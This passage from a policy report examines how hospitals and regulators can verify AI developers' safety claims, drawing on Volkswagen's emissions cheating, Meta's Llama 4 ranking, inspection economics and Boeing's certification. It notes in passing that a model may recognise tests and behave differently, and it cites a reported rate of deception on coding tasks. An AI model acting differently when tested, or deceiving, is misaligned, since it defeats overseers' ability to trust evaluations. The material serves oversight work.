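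The FDA lets a manufacturer release a batch despite an unexplained failure, but only after a full investigation. In its example, a first result of 89.5% is followed by seven between 98.8% and 99.1%, and nothing in the production records looks unusual. After a confirmed failure, the manufacturer must extend the investigation to other batches that may share the cause. The hospital should likewise recheck other claims that rest on the same snapshot or test method, and warn other hospitals.

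### Asking the developer for a correction

If the bare model fails the test too, staff should send the developer the snapshot name, dates, settings, grading rules and some of the failed replies. They should ask whether it can reproduce the failures, whether anything changed, and whether it still stands by the published figure. Two weeks is a reasonable deadline for a first answer. Meanwhile, the nurse should stay in place, even if the developer's early explanation sounds plausible.

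The developer can correct the claim or the model. A narrower claim, such as "under 1% with our recommended system prompt", may be honest, but it is useful only to customers who use that prompt. A repaired model must be tested on new requests. In either case, the card should show the old figure, the new figure, and the date and reason for the change.

Public corrections of safety figures are few and fairly minor. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a chart in its presentation showed a 50% rate of deception on coding tasks, while its written announcement gave 16.5%. Viewers noticed because the bar for 50% was shorter than the bar for an older model's 47.4%, and OpenAI apologised for the errors in its charts. In the other clear example, Anthropic corrected a risk rating in its June 2026 card from "low" to "very low". Both corrections made the model look safer, and neither followed an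 outsider's re-test. Two cases are too few to show whether developers are slower to correct figures that make their models look too safe, but deployers shouldn't count on a prompt correction.

### Products that behaved differently under test

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a manufacturer that cheated on a test. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen model had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

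Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions explained the results, and it recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. Repeating the official test would never have exposed the deception. Regulators needed a test under different conditions, a second test after the supposed repair, and the power to withhold an approval Volkswagen wanted.

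In a milder case from AI, the company tested one version of a model and released another. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score that placed it second on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had optimised for conversation. The version whose weights Meta released ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and it denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and changed the policy.

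Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it concealed less than Volkswagen did. But a customer who read only the ranking would have expected a much more popular model than the one on offer. The score measured popularity, and the same substitution would matter more for a safety claim. A deployer would detect it the same way, by testing the version it can use.

### How light testing can be exploited

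A developer that knows which claims an outsider will test, and when, can concentrate its effort there. Under the hospital's light testing, staff check one of six ordinary claims at each release and cover all six before reshuffling. Once the developer sees questions about jargon, it can therefore infer that jargon probably won't come up again for several releases.

Drawing one of the six claims at random for each release, regardless of past draws, closes this gap because every claim always has a one-in-six chance of being tested. However, any given claim then has a 16% chance of going ten releases without a test. Staff could therefore draw at random but also test any claim they haven't checked for ten releases.

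A developer could also give better service to accounts it recognises as testers. To make its tests harder to recognise, the hospital can send them through the same account as its live traffic, at ordinary times of day. A developer is unlikely to rig a model to fool one hospital group, but a government's or hospital association's verdict could affect enough sales to make rigging worthwhile.

Keeping the questions private usually helps, but a secret test can still measure the wrong thing. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Private questions narrowed the gap between test scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few, because hiding part of a test can also change which abilities it rewards. The simulation is meant to generate hypotheses and is not evidence about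 real developers.

### When a false claim pays

Economists who study law enforcement, a field that Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey, compare what an offender gains with what it can expect to pay. Let *g* be the gain from a false claim, *F* the penalty, and *p* the probability of paying it. If the developer keeps the gain even when caught, it expects to make *g* − *pF*. The claim is unprofitable only if

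pF > g, or p > g/F

With a gain of $2 million and a penalty of $50 million, *p* must exceed 4%. If the developer also loses the gain when caught, the threshold falls to *g*/(*g* + *F*), or 3.8%.

A developer that makes a false claim is much less likely to pay the penalty than to be tested. Suppose outsiders test 20% of claims, catch 95% of the false ones they test, and a quarter of those cases end in the full penalty. Then *p*, the probability of paying, is 4.75%, which is just enough to deter. If only a tenth of those cases end in the full penalty, *p* is 1.9% and lying is profitable on average.

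The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would forbid a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, in the report it publishes with a new frontier model. It would exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, so the deterrent would depend heavily on how many days a court counts.

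| Days counted | Maximum penalty | Probability of paying needed to deter a $2 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| 10 | $10 million | 20% |
| 50 | $50 million | 4% |
| 365 | $365 million | 0.5% |

A court might not treat one false sentence as a new violation on every day it stayed online. The developer's gain from the claim may also grow each day. The bill's "very large" developers have more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. For a developer at that minimum, a false claim that raised revenue by 1% would bring in about $46,000 a day, and *p* would have to exceed 4.6% for the expected penalty to exceed that amount, even at the maximum penalty. For a developer with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, a 1% increase is worth $1 million a day, which equals the maximum penalty, so the penalty could never exceed the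 extra revenue. Revenue overstates the gain, since serving more customers costs money, but the bill's penalties look weak for the largest companies.

The heavier penalties are for breaking a government emergency order to restrict a dangerous model, not for the false claim that may have hidden the danger. A developer that broke such an order would face up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill is stricter about what a very large developer tells the government after an outside assessment. A material misrepresentation there carries the $1 million penalty, and that provision has no explicit requirement that the developer knew it was false.

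Fines also do little about honest mistakes, which probably cause many of the wrong figures in developers' cards. A rule that punishes only known falsehoods can discourage a developer from checking an attractive result closely. A duty to correct a figure within a fixed time after a confirmed re-test would cover both lies and mistakes.

### Testing past offenders more

Inspectors with small budgets can deter cheating by making an offence affect the offender's later inspections. Greenberg (1984), in *Avoiding tax avoidance*, designed a scheme that puts taxpayers in three groups: a small one with a reasonable chance of an audit, a large one with a small chance, and a third that is always audited. People caught cheating in the first group move to the second. If an audit there finds them honest, they return to the first group, but if it catches them cheating again, they move to the third permanently.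 The fear of permanent audits keeps people in the second group honest, so the third should stay empty. In theory, the scheme can make evasion as rare as the authorities like without a larger budget.

In 1988, Winston Harrington applied a similar idea to pollution, with two groups and a way back for offenders that comply. *Regulatory dealing* describes the puzzle he wanted to explain. Firms complied a significant part of the time, even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance. Harrington's answer was that a violation also brings closer inspection later. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, that the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. If that is right, the compliance seen in practice is weaker evidence that targeting past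 offenders works.

Losing access to lighter testing can add a lot to a penalty. Suppose a developer had to pay for a formal audit at each release until it had 15 clean releases. At Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, the audits would cost $4.5 million to $9 million. A $1 million fine alone would not deter a $2 million gain, even if the developer were certain to be penalized. With the audit costs added, the chance of being penalized would need to be only 20% to 36%.

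Returning a developer to full testing works as a penalty only if the developer bears the cost. Otherwise the hospital pays for about 50 extra hours of pharmacists' time at each release, and the developer pays nothing. The hospital could use its contract to make the developer pay for those hours, or publish the failure so that the developer risks losing other customers.

A harsh scheme also needs accurate tests. The hospital's dosing test wrongly fails an assistant with a 0.1% failure rate about 8% of the time. Over ten tests, such an assistant would have a 57% chance of failing at least once, so permanent penalties for failed tests would eventually fall on most honest developers. Requiring a second failure on a new sample reduces the 57% to about 6%.

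### Random checks and scheduled ones

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask when unpredictable inspections are worthwhile. In their model, a firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. Quality switches between high and low partly by chance, but the firm's effort makes high quality more likely. Inspections cost the regulator money and reveal the firm's quality to everyone.

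If the regulator mainly wants to make the firm work hard, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. With a fixed date, the firm can engage in "window dressing", working hard just before the inspection and relaxing afterwards. A schedule is better if the regulator mainly wants information, because an inspection soon after the last one will probably find nothing new. When both matter, the best policy starts with a period without inspections, after which the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool for random inspection.

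The hospital could use a version of this for its ordinary claims under reduced testing, which have a six-month limit. It could run no test for 60 days, then test with a one-in-120 chance each day, and test on day 180 if it hasn't already. The average gap would be about 136 days. The developer could safely relax for the first 60 days, but not after that.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly:

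- An inspection reveals quality completely. Fifty-nine requests reveal much less, especially if the model recognises tests.
- Everyone sees the result. Most deployers keep theirs private, so a failure barely affects the developer's reputation.
- The regulator commits to its policy in advance. The US government's testing framework is voluntary and secret, and a government that relies on a developer's models may not carry out a threat against it.
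- Quality can change at any moment. AI models change most at releases, which the developer schedules, so a test at each release is worth more than a surprise on a quiet Tuesday.

The model also assumes that the firm knows its own quality, which is doubtful for AI. Varas and colleagues say their results extend to firms that don't know their quality. They expect direct financial incentives to favour scheduled checks, because the regulator then relies less on surprise, so random checks are more valuable without strong penalties. The hospital should test at every release and use random dates only for extra tests between releases.

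### How Boeing regained its authority

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can let a manufacturer issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA withdrew this authority from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. In September 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production quality, the FAA (2025) returned the authority for some aircraft of both types. Boeing and the FAA would issue certificates in alternate weeks, freeing FAA inspectors to watch critical assembly work, examine trends and check that employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

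The following July, the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data showed comparable findings in Boeing's weeks and its own. Boeing regained the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on July 20, 2026, more than six years after losing it for the 737 MAX. The FAA continues its inspections and audits of the factories.

Alternating weeks allowed a good comparison, because both sides examined aircraft from the same production lines. If Boeing's staff had been too lenient, the FAA should have found more problems in its own weeks. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing them. The FAA's announcement gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the comparison could have detected. Both sides might also have missed the same defects.

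The FAA kept other limits in place and relaxed them separately. It capped 737 MAX production after a panel blew off one of the jets in flight in January 2024. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the cap rose gradually from 38 a month to 47 by the summer of 2026. The restored authority also did not cover all new production. In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the FAA had added a new 737 assembly line to Boeing's production certificate for its Everett factory. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from that line.

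An AI assessor could improve on the alternating weeks by splitting one set of requests at random, having the developer test one half, testing the other half itself, and publishing both failure counts. If the developer found 10 failures in 1,000 requests and the assessor found 25 in another 1,000, the developer would need to explain the gap, because chance alone would produce one that large in the developer's favour less than 1% of the time.

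### A rule for restoring lighter testing

After a confirmed failure, the developer returns to full testing. It can earn lighter testing again for ordinary claims when it has met these conditions:

1. It has explained the failure and published a correction.
2. The repaired model has passed a full-sized test on new requests.
3. It has had enough clean releases since the failure.
4. At the last of those releases, its own results and an outsider's have agreed on randomly split requests.

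The number of clean releases needed to restore trust should depend on whether the failure was an honest mistake. An honest mistake gives little reason to discount the developer's earlier successes. Suppose a developer had ten clean releases, then one failure, then five more clean releases. With a uniform prior, the chance that its next release is clean is 16/18, or 89%. That is slightly higher than the 86% for a newcomer with five clean releases, so the usual five are enough.

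If a developer used deception, its earlier successes may also have been the result of deception, so the hospital should discard them and keep the failure. After *s* new clean releases, the chance that the next one is clean is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 3), which reaches the newcomer's 86% only when *s* is 11. At four to six releases a year, that takes about two to three years. A developer that refuses to provide the records needed to tell a mistake from deception should face the same wait, because otherwise it could shorten its wait by withholding them.

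When a developer loses lighter testing, it should learn the conditions for regaining it, so that neither side can change them later. The FRONTIER Act bill would similarly require emergency orders to state the criteria for lifting them, and would give the government 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift one.
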